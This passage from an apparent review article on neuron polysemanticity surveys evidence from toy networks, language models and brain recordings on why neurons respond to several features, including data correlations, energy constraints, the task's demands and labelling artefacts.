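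Jermyn and colleagues used this to choose which solution training reached. They started the biases around −1, which kept every neuron from firing and stopped all learning from the data. Weight decay on the biases alone then slowly brought them back towards zero, until neurons began to fire and the network could learn. They turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks were solutions to the original problem. The networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried, with about the same loss as before. The method worked about as well as the best L1 penalty.

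Some mixed neurons remained, and their number followed the size of the compressed input rather than the number of features:

| Numbers in the compressed input | Remaining polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|
| 32 | 33 |
| 64 | 65 |
| 128 | 130 |

Together, these neurons compute an almost linear function that raises each output slightly in proportion to its feature's strength. The compressed input has only as many independent directions as it has numbers, so the network needs no more neurons than that to compute this function. They are mixed because the correction applies to all features at once, and adding neurons to the layer wouldn't change that.

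Wider layers did have more monosemantic neurons overall. The loss fell with width until there was about one neuron per feature, and then changed little. Starting with negative biases slightly raised the loss in layers of 256 to 512 neurons, but slightly lowered it in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. That may explain why mixed solutions did better in the narrower layers, but not why networks with 1,024 neurons still learned them when their biases started near zero.

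The solutions weren't equally good in a harder task, where the network had to output the absolute values of differences between features. More monosemantic networks had lower loss, but some runs still ended with mostly mixed neurons. In those runs, training had settled on a worse solution even though a better, more monosemantic one existed.

### When features rarely occur together

Chan considers such low-loss but suboptimal solutions one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. Chan argues that sparsity makes them harder to escape, because mixing two features that rarely occur together adds little to the loss.

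The rotated code with a ReLU makes a squared error of 2 when the dog and the aeroplane are both present, and none otherwise. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, this adds 2p² to the average loss. Leaving out one of the features would add about p. At p = 0.01, mixing the features adds 0.0002 to the loss and leaving one out adds about 0.01, so separating the features reduces the loss by about a fiftieth as much as learning a missing one.

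At p = 0.001, the ratio is one to 500. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, about two would contain one of the features, but both features would appear in the same input only about once every 1,000 batches. The rare correction could easily be smaller than the effects of regularization or random variation between batches.

Chan checked the argument on small networks that computed absolute values or the logical AND of pairs of inputs. These tasks had a perfect solution with features aligned to neurons. Under many settings, training consistently stopped at a low but nonzero loss, even with large batches and several optimizers. Sparsity and weight decay seemed to matter most. Chan mentions these runs only in a footnote, without figures.

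Much wider networks consistently reached zero loss but still had polysemantic neurons. Rare co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation there, because a network with zero loss has no error left to correct. Chan suspects initialization and training dynamics also play a part. Another possible reason is that overlapping arrangements greatly outnumber separate ones, which is the explanation *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* gave for its own networks.

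The argument also works better for neurons with two features than for those with hundreds. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, each feature was active in one input out of 64. If a neuron responds to two features, both are therefore active in under 2% of the inputs where at least one is. But if a neuron responds to 300 features, whenever one is active, almost five others are too on average. The mixing therefore shows up constantly during training, so something else must keep such neurons mixed.

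### An activation function designed for alignment

If training gives features too little reason to line up with neurons, a different activation function could give them more. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this in language models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each activation by its share in a softmax over the layer:

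SoLU(x)ₖ = xₖ exp(xₖ)/Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

Large activations therefore suppress small ones. If a feature puts an activation of 4 on one of four neurons, about 3.8 remains. If the feature is rotated so that it puts 2 on each of the four neurons, its length is still 4, but each activation falls to 0.5 and the length falls to 1.

To compare neurons fairly, evaluators looked at passages on which each neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They examined 60 neurons from each model:

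| Model size | Standard activation function | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% interpretable | About 60% interpretable |
| 64 layers | 33% interpretable | 42% interpretable |

The improvement in the smaller models was consistent across four sizes. With 60 neurons per model, the difference at 64 layers is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this performance loss but also weakened the pressure on features to align with neurons. LayerNorm rescales the whole activation vector, so it can restore features that SoLU has made small. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU was about halfway in interpretability between the standard model and the model with both, so SoLU accounted for only part of the gain.

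Elhage, Hume and colleagues suspected the networks were using small activations to carry features in superposition past SoLU. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, especially at low activations, though the sorting was not blind. They took this, and the recovery in performance, as moderate evidence for superposition.

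SoLU suppresses any feature that a layer spreads over many neurons, whether or not the layer has more features than neurons. A layer with enough neurons to separate its features, but whose features don't line up with those neurons, would therefore also perform worse with SoLU and recover with LayerNorm. LayerNorm was originally added to fix possible problems with activation scale and optimization, and fixing these could also account for some of the recovery.

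A later note on *Softmax Linear Units* is more pessimistic about the paper's measure of interpretability. A neuron's strongest activations may all come from one feature while its weaker ones come from many others, particularly in a network designed to make large activations clean. The experiment shows that an activation function can change which features dominate a neuron with little loss in performance, but not that the neurons became monosemantic.

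## Can the task or the data make mixed neurons the better solution?

In most of the cases so far, a network with one feature per neuron would have had a loss at least as low as the trained network's. But some tasks are impossible with such neurons, however many there are, and on some data mixed neurons give a lower loss.

### Multiplying two numbers

Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to output the product of two independent numbers, x and y. If each neuron depends on only one of the inputs, the output has the form f(x) + g(y). The outputs for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then have the same total as the outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because both totals equal f(1) + f(−1) + g(1) + g(−1). But the true products add up to 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Adding more neurons that each depend on one input doesn't help, so some neurons have to depend on both.

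In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan trained a network with four ReLU neurons on this task. A simplified version of its solution is

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(−x − y), h₃ = ReLU(x − y), h₄ = ReLU(y − x),

output = ½(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/2.

The idea comes from the identity xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. ReLU neurons can't compute squares exactly, so the network replaces each square with a function made of straight lines, here an absolute value. Some examples:

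| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −3 |

The output always has the same sign as the product xy, and its size is the smaller of |x| and |y|. When x and y have the same sign, |x + y| is the sum of their sizes and |x − y| is the difference, so half of |x + y| − |x − y| is the smaller size. When the signs differ, the two values swap and the result is negative. The size of the true product is the smaller size times the larger, so the output is exact when the larger size is 1. If x and y follow standard normal distributions, as in Chan's experiment, this formula accounts for 76% of the variance of the product, or 88% if the output weights are about 1.55 times as large.

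Every neuron depends on both inputs. A researcher who set y to zero would find that neuron 1 responds to positive x, and one who set x to zero would find that it responds to positive y. The neuron would look polysemantic, but the layer isn't short of neurons, since it has four and the problem has only two dimensions. A rotation of the activations even separates everything:

- ½(h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄) = x
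- ½(h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄) = y
- ½(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) = the output
- ½(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄) = the larger of |x| and |y|

One reply is that x + y and x − y are the real features. On this view, each neuron responds to either the positive or the negative values of a single feature, so none is polysemantic. Chan has some sympathy for this view, and it has some support from the experiments, since training produced similar solutions with different random seeds, data and settings. But other pairs also work, such as x + 2y and x − 2y, because xy = [(x + 2y)² − (x − 2y)²]/8. A wider network could use several such pairs at once, and it would then be hard to say which were the real features.

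Networks trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, seem to have a similar problem. They have to multiply sines and cosines of their inputs. Chan notes that such a layer as a whole can be described simply, in terms of products like cos(a)cos(b), but that looking at its neurons one by one is unlikely to reveal this description.

These networks don't need many dimensions either. Prieto and colleagues took a modular addition network and kept only the few directions in its embeddings that carry the relevant sines and cosines, replacing over 90% of the dimensions with their averages. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed only those few directions instead, it fell to 3%. They found a similar result in a network that had to give the relative positions of pairs of American cities, which relied mainly on two directions for the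 cities' coordinates. These experiments concern directions in the embeddings, not neurons, but they show that a network can have many more dimensions than it needs for a task that requires combining inputs.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have a more general argument for mixing, which depends on how other neurons use the mixed responses. A neuron that responds to several variables has linear mixed selectivity if its response is the sum of separate responses to each variable, and nonlinear mixed selectivity otherwise.

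A readout that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold can sort inputs into two classes. If the inputs are two variables, a and b, each 0 or 1, there are 16 ways to sort their four combinations. With one neuron for each variable, the readout can produce 14 of them. The other two depend on whether a and b differ, which no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can detect. Adding a third neuron whose activation is a + b doesn't help, because the readout can already compute that sum. But a third neuron whose activation is ab, which is 1 only when both variables are 1, makes all 16 possible. For example, a + b − 2ab is 1 when the variables differ and 0 when they match.

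In 2013, neuroscientists looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in turn and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, it had to either recognize the sequence or pick out the two objects in order by moving its eyes. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the other three, so with two kinds of test there were 24 conditions.

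The researchers estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways of sorting these conditions into two classes a linear readout could produce during the second delay. They took the base-2 logarithm of their estimate as the dimension of the activity. With enough neurons, the dimension reached its maximum of 24, while simulated neurons that each encoded one variable gave less than 8. The recordings didn't include enough neurons for this analysis, so the researchers added artificial ones by relabelling the objects in recorded responses, and checked that this didn't create extra dimensions.

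They also compared correct and incorrect trials in the recall task. The dimension was lower when the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify both objects from the neurons' activity. This difference disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of the mixing, but not when they subtracted the linear part. So nonlinear mixing was associated with correct performance, though the recordings can't show that losing it caused the mistakes.

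Like the multiplication network, this example involves no shortage of neurons, since 24 conditions need far fewer than 237. It also raises the same question about what counts as a feature. A set of 24 neurons that each responded to one condition would have the same high dimension. Each neuron would be specific to its condition but mixed with respect to the three task variables. The researchers ruled out this arrangement because the responses were too dense.

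Mixed neurons help most when a linear readout must support many different classifications. A network trained on one fixed task needs only the combinations that task uses, and its later layers can compute more of them.

### What mixing costs

Mixing can also make it harder to recover the separate variables. In many visual areas, a neuron's response to two objects is roughly a weighted average of its responses to each one alone. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (Orhan and Ma, 2014) analyses how much information about each object survives this averaging when the neurons are noisy.

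Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose that two stimuli have strengths s₁ and s₂, and that the neurons respond with

ws₁ + (1 − w)s₂ and (1 − w)s₁ + ws₂,

plus independent noise of variance σ². Solving these two equations for s₁ gives an estimate with variance

σ²[w² + (1 − w)²]/(2w − 1)².

| Weight on the neuron's main stimulus (w) | Variance of each estimate, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
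| 1 (no mixing) | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 13 |
| 0.55 | 51 |
| 0.5 | Unlimited |

As w approaches ½, the two neurons become copies of each other, and only the average of the stimuli remains.

Orhan and Ma used a more realistic model with many neurons, each tuned to a different value of a circular variable. They found that averaging usually did more harm than a large drop in response strength or a large increase in noise. The harm grew with the number of objects. It was smaller when the weights varied between neurons, and much smaller for another common kind of mixing, in which one stimulus divides the response to the other. They suggest that attention helps mainly by picking out one stimulus from the mixture rather than by strengthening responses or reducing noise.

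But mixing doesn't have to make the estimates worse. If the two neurons respond with (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 instead, each estimate has a variance of σ², the same as without mixing. This is the rotated code from the previous section. The estimates in the table get worse because the neurons mix the stimuli in nearly the same proportions.

In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue that nonlinear mixing can protect against noise. The monkeys' task shows how this could work. Suppose each of the 24 conditions has its own neuron, with an activation of √3. Any two conditions are then √6, or about 2.4, apart in activation space. Now suppose ten neurons each represent one value of one variable, with an activation of 1. Three are active at a time, so the sum of squared activations is still 3, but two conditions that differ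 in only one variable are √2, or about 1.4, apart. They are therefore easier to mistake for each other when there is noise. The first code needs more neurons, however, so it suits a layer with neurons to spare.

Orhan and Ma point out another drawback. A code that moves similar inputs further apart also moves noisy versions of the same input further apart, even though a readout should treat those versions as the same.

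### When correlated features share a neuron

Some mixing comes from the data rather than the task. Chan suggests that a network may use a single neuron for a weighted combination of two strongly correlated features.

Weight decay can favor mixed neurons in a layer of any width. For example, a linear autoencoder with tied weights might receive two features that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. If the loss is the squared error plus μ times the sum of the squared weights, training keeps a direction only if its variance is above μ/2. With μ = 0.3, the threshold is 0.15, so the network keeps the sum and drops the difference. Every active neuron then responds equally to both features. If the features were uncorrelated, the network would keep both.

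A network that has dropped the difference between two features can no longer tell them apart, so it has arguably learned only one feature. It is harder to say when a network that keeps both features should still mix them.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, studied this under two constraints on biological neurons. Activations can't be negative, and the network should use little energy, measured by the average sum of squared activations. They proved that if the features are independent and each activation is a linear function of them, every code with the lowest energy for a given total variance has at most one feature per neuron.

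Mixed neurons use more energy than separate ones because they need larger biases. Suppose that two independent features, e₁ and e₂, both vary between −a and a with a mean of zero. A neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can reach −1.4a, so it needs a bias of 1.4a to avoid going negative. This bias adds 1.96a² to its energy, measured as average squared activation. Two separate neurons with weights 0.8 and −0.6 need biases of 0.8a and 0.6a, which add only 0.64a² + 0.36a² = a². The variance is the same in both cases, so the difference in energy comes entirely from the biases.

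The proof requires linear neurons. In a corrected version of the paper, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four ReLU neurons, the same as the multiplication network's hidden neurons apart from a scaling factor. If the features are uniform between −1 and 1, these mixed neurons have an energy of ⅔, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with readout weights of the same overall size. The mixed neurons use less energy because each responds to only the positive or the negative side of its combination of features and needs no bias.

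But four ReLU neurons that represent the positive and negative sides of e₁ and e₂ separately also have an energy of ⅔. Energy is therefore no reason to prefer either code in this example, but a task that requires the product would favour the mixed one.

Simulations by Whittington and colleagues are consistent with this. Under their constraints, deep ReLU networks separated six independent features in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures of the features. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones separated the features. They attribute the early mixing to the nonlinear computation those layers must perform.

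### The range of the data

Real features are rarely independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2024) derives exactly when mixing is optimal, for any finite dataset, in a linear autoencoder with nonnegative activations and more neurons than features. The autoencoder must reconstruct every feature perfectly while minimizing its energy plus a penalty on its squared weights.

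Let s₁ and s₂ be two features with their means subtracted, and choose their signs so that each reaches at least as far above zero as below it. The best code has one feature per neuron if and only if every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)².

The minima are over the dataset, and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product of the two features. The first term is the squared bias that a mixed neuron needs, and the second is the variance that it gains or loses because the features are correlated. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of two separate neurons. If even one pair of weights violates the inequality, at least some neurons in the best code are mixed. This condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty.

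The following table compares two neurons that each represent one feature with two that represent (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, using the smallest biases that keep the activations from going negative:

| Values that occur | Correlation | Energy of separate neurons | Energy of mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), equally often | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but 90% of cases have equal signs | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
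| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), equally often | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the first two datasets, both features can take their lowest values at once, so a neuron that adds them needs a large bias. In the third, one feature is always zero when the other is at an extreme, so the sum never falls below −1 and the mixed neurons need smaller biases. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the left side of the inequality is 4 for the first dataset and 1 for the third, while the right side is 2 for both.

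Correlation alone therefore doesn't determine whether mixed neurons are better. Separate neurons are better for the second dataset, despite its strong correlation, and mixed neurons are better for the third, which has none. The most important factor is whether extreme values of the features occur together in every combination. Dorrell and colleagues proved that separate neurons are always best if they do.

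The condition also covers features that are either present or absent. Suppose that 10% of images contain an animal and 4% contain a dog. Dogs are animals, so the combination of "dog" without "animal" never occurs. Separate "animal" and "dog" neurons with activations of 0 or 1 have an energy of 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. If the first neuron instead responds only to animals other than dogs, the energy falls to 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, and the next layer can still recover "animal" by adding the two activations. That neuron computes "animal" minus "dog", so it is mixed with respect to the original features. The weights 1 and −1 violate the inequality, which confirms that the best code mixes the features.

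Dorrell and colleagues first tested the condition in a linear model, where removing one data point from a corner of the range was enough to switch the best code from separate to mixed neurons. They then trained nonlinear networks to locate the single bright pixel in an image by reporting which region it was in and where it was within that region. With ReLUs and penalties on activations and weights, the hidden neurons separated these two variables if they were independent. Removing corner combinations from the data caused strong mixing. Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing, even when the mutual information between the two variables was the same. An autoencoder and a model trained on realistic images showed the same trend.

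The networks in these experiments were trained with the penalties that the theory assumes. Without them, the hidden layer in the pixel task did not separate even independent variables. The linear theory also requires perfect reconstruction, so an extremely rare combination can count as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the best code ignored very rare combinations. In practice, the range that matters probably includes only combinations that occur often enough to affect training.

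The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves, had different results. In one, the cells still encoded only position when rewards were present. In the other, their firing patterns shifted towards the rewards, so they responded to both position and reward. Dorrell and colleagues point out that reward and position were correlated in both experiments. But the first included periods with randomly placed rewards, so every combination of the two could occur, while the second kept the possible reward positions fixed for the day. In their simulations, separate neurons encoded position and reward as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and neurons became mixed when none did.

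Correlated data can also make neurons look mixed when they aren't. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented only one object. When they analysed the neurons using only two of the objects, the neurons that represented the third appeared to respond to both. This effect may be common in brain recordings. *INTENSE* (2026), which introduces a method for analysing calcium imaging data, attributes about 40% of the apparent mixed selectivity in a set of hippocampal recordings to correlations among the behavioural variables.

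### Words that occur together

Correlations also shaped the feature directions in Prieto and colleagues' word experiments, where words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions. The layers had fewer dimensions than there were words, so these experiments concern superposition.

The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. Although no two months had perpendicular directions, a linear decoder could recover the months with an average R² of 0.98. The network needed overlap to reconstruct some words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but it did much better when related words were present. This context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles".

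Prieto and colleagues found that related words formed clear clusters in a layer of 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. As the layer grew, some groups of related features lost their structure before others. The months, for example, became nearly perpendicular before the Roman numerals did.

These results don't show that correlated features share neurons in a layer with enough neurons to represent each feature separately, because the hidden layer has no privileged basis and the study measures overlap between directions, not the selectivity of neurons. But the effect of weight decay agrees with the two-feature calculation above, where the penalty alone merged correlated features.

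### Can correlation explain unrelated features?

Features that seem unrelated may be correlated in ways that people don't notice. Chan gives the example of image datasets, which can contain traces of particular cameras or editing software. If two kinds of object often appeared in photographs from the same source, representing them together could be useful to a network. But Chan doubts that either hidden correlations or the demands of computation can explain the clearest cases in language models, where the features are almost certainly unrelated.

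The condition of Dorrell and colleagues supports this doubt. Suppose two unrelated features each occur independently in 1% of inputs. All four combinations of present and absent occur, so separate neurons are best, but only slightly. A neuron that responds equally to both features has an average squared activation of 0.0202, while two separate neurons have a total of 0.02. If the features never occur together, this difference disappears, although their correlation is then only about −0.01. The network would still need another way to tell the two features apart, such as a neuron that indicates the context.

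The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found responding to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text may be a case like this. Few passages contain more than one of these, so combining them on one neuron does little harm. But the same is true of many other combinations of rare features, so it can't explain why the network combined these four. That would require another cause, such as superposition or chance in the starting weights.

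## When is a neuron polysemantic only in appearance?

A researcher can mistake a neuron that responds to a single feature for a polysemantic one if they sort its inputs by the wrong property. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" is active in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers. Sorting those sentences by meaning gives two unrelated topics, even though the neuron responds only to the word they share.

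### Shared words and shared meanings

In 2026, researchers measured how much shared words contribute to the overlap between neurons' responses in language models. They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" as a lender in both | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

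The researchers chose 407 nouns and verbs that each had two clearly different meanings. Only 251 of them had a usable synonym. The sentences came from a collection in which people had labelled word meanings, with 5 to 15 sentences per meaning. The researchers recorded the hidden neurons' activations at the chosen word in nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of these activation vectors.

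The researchers consistently found that one word used in two senses produced more similar activations than two synonyms did, which suggests that the neurons did not respond mainly to meaning.

Their lexical contribution ratio expresses how much of the similarity comes from the word itself. A simple version is

(S_word − S_neither)/(S_both − S_neither),

where S_word is the average similarity for pairs that share only the word, S_both for pairs that share the word and its meaning, and S_neither for pairs that share neither. Similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, give a ratio of 0.75. The main version also uses the synonym pairs, and it is negative if sharing a meaning makes activations more alike than sharing a word does. The two versions changed in much the same way from layer to layer.

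In GPT-2, the main ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. A high starting value is expected because a language model first turns each word into a fixed vector, whatever the word means in that sentence. The ratio for those vectors alone was 0.71. Later layers can use the surrounding words to separate the meanings. In ELECTRA, however, the ratio reached 0.25 halfway through the network and then rose to 0.54 in the last layer.

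The researchers repeated the comparison in three of the models with 20 nouns from Wikipedia, because their main collection dates from the 1960s. Sharing a word again had a larger effect than sharing a meaning in every layer. GPT-2's ratio again fell, but its values were much higher, dropping from 0.98 to 0.57. The ratio evidently depends on the words and texts used.

### How many neurons does this affect?

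The similarity of whole activation vectors can't show whether a particular neuron is polysemantic, so the researchers also looked at neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word form. But correcting the score for shared words removed the label from only 6.5 to 10.4% of the flagged neurons.

The two figures differ because one counts pairs of inputs and the other counts neurons. Suppose a neuron is active for ten sentences containing "bank" and four containing "guitar". These 14 sentences form 91 pairs, and 51 of the pairs, or 56%, share a word. If those are excluded, the remaining 40 pairs each combine a "bank" sentence with a "guitar" sentence, so the neuron still counts as polysemantic. A neuron active only for the ten "bank" sentences would no longer count as polysemantic, because all its pairs share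 the word.

The 57% figure therefore supports the claim that much of the overlap the score measures comes from repeated words. The smaller figure is the better guide to how many neurons the score misclassifies, and by that figure about nine in ten flagged neurons still look polysemantic. Neither figure shows whether superposition or something else caused the remaining cases.

The researchers point out that the 57% applies only to words with several meanings. Their correction is also hard to use on ordinary text because someone has to label the meaning of each word. As an alternative, they tried removing the directions in activation space that carry word form. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, lowered the average ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and by 51% in a model with a billion parameters. They found these directions using a dictionary of synonyms, and a method without one recovered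 them only in part.

### What happens when the neurons are removed?

The researchers also tested which neurons GPT-2 uses to tell meanings apart. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for two meanings differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if they differed by less than half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's hidden neurons were sense-selective in any layer.

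GPT-2 normally identified the right meaning 73% of the time, judging by the words it predicted next. Switching off sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for sense-blind neurons. For "bank", switching off the neurons selective for the financial meaning made GPT-2 worse at predicting sentences about finance but not sentences about rivers. Switching off sense-blind neurons had almost no effect on either.

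This is good evidence that the selective neurons help the model distinguish meanings, but weaker evidence about the blind ones. A neuron that is equally active for both meanings can't help the model choose between them, whether it detects a word or mixes two concepts, so the small drop in accuracy fits both explanations. All the effects were also small, under 3 points of perplexity (a measure of prediction error), because each test removed only about 150 of several thousand neurons. The researchers rely mainly on the sentence comparisons.

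Between 18 and 36% of the sparse autoencoder features examined responded to both meanings of a word. The share was about the same with 128,000 features as with 32,000. If the smaller autoencoder had merged the meanings because it had too few features, the larger one should have separated more of them. The result is easier to explain if these features represent the words themselves rather than their meanings.

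### Patterns in the strongest examples

Researchers often judge a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be misleading. They studied the 768-coordinate vector that the final layer of BERT, an early transformer, produces for a whole sentence, and treated each coordinate as a neuron.

Coordinate 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of three datasets. Its strongest examples from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were sentences that began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A reader would probably call the coordinate monosemantic after seeing the examples from one dataset, but polysemantic after seeing all three.

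To find out whether such patterns mean anything, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets they had drawn at random:

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

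Random directions produce patterns because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one sentence lies far out in some direction, its neighbours do too, so the ten strongest examples tend to come from the same cluster. Another dataset fills a different region of the space and has a different cluster at its edge. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using the vectors. Some annotators also saw many more patterns than others, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

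The comparison between coordinates and random directions is not very precise. Shi and colleagues note that it has no confidence intervals, and with so few sets, a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The result also can't show that hidden neurons are no more meaningful than random directions, because no activation function acts directly on these coordinates.

Some of the patterns were also real. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a coordinate's value rose. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of coordinate-word pairs. Chance would produce it in only 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, and almost never in all four.

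Shi and colleagues list dataset-dependent descriptions as one alternative explanation for observations that motivated the superposition hypothesis. But looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also hide polysemanticity, which was the worry about the SoLU evaluation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small part of its effect on the network, and that its weaker activations often come from very different inputs.

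### When the right label is missing

Labels can be wrong even when the examples are representative. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that detects pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three:

| Description | Activating images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap score |
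|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The overlap score is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Only "pet" gets the maximum score of 1. If the researcher's list did not include "pet", "dog" would score best, and the cat would look like a second meaning.

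The first column also shows why the strongest examples are not enough to choose a description, because "animal" fits the activating images as well as "pet" does. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions, and only five reliably distinguished a correct description from one that was too narrow or too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses one of the five, the correlation between the presence of the described concept and the neuron's activations across all inputs.

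A loose criterion can make the problem worse. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they responded to each class of text, and called a neuron polysemantic if it was in the top 30% for more than one class. The top-30% lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 30%, and any neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be on both lists. Chance matters more when there are more classes. One of their datasets has 14, and if the 14 lists were independent, about 95% of all neurons would appear on at least two.

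Haider and colleagues also found that different classes tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron. In a Llama model, one neuron had fairly low activations for business articles that touched on world affairs or sport, moderate ones for ordinary business news, and high ones for business articles about technology. They interpret these ranges as separate concepts sharing a neuron. But a neuron that tracked a single graded property, such as how technical a business article is, would give the same result.

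In intervention experiments, changing a neuron only within its activation range for one class did less damage to the other classes than switching it off, by up to 25 percentage points. This doesn't settle whether the neuron is polysemantic. The same result would occur if the neuron tracked a single graded property, because the narrower change affects fewer inputs from the other classes.

### Properties without a name

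Sometimes a neuron looks polysemantic because nobody has thought of the property it represents. The multiplication network is a mild example, since a neuron that computes x + y looks mixed to anyone who considers only x and y.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a clearer case, a group of 15 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. One of them responds to images in which fine detail on one side meets a smoother area on the other. The detail can be the mesh of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head, the brushed metal of a music player or the text of a watermark. A list of these objects alone would make the neuron look highly polysemantic. Olah and colleagues write that these neurons confused them at first but seemed simple in retrospect. The contrast between detailed and smooth areas is useful to the network because it often marks the edge of an object in front of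 a blurred background.

Several tests support this explanation. Images generated to excite a neuron in different ways all contained the contrast. The neurons also responded to artificial patterns that contained no objects, only fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations. The neurons' incoming weights came mainly from two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. The two groups had opposite effects on each side.

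Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they trained a network to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 images that differed as much as possible while still exciting the neuron strongly. When they showed such images to the mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image. For many neurons, the images shared a two-part structure that nobody had described before. One part of the neuron's visual field had to contain a fixed, coarse pattern, while the other could contain almost any section of a finer texture.

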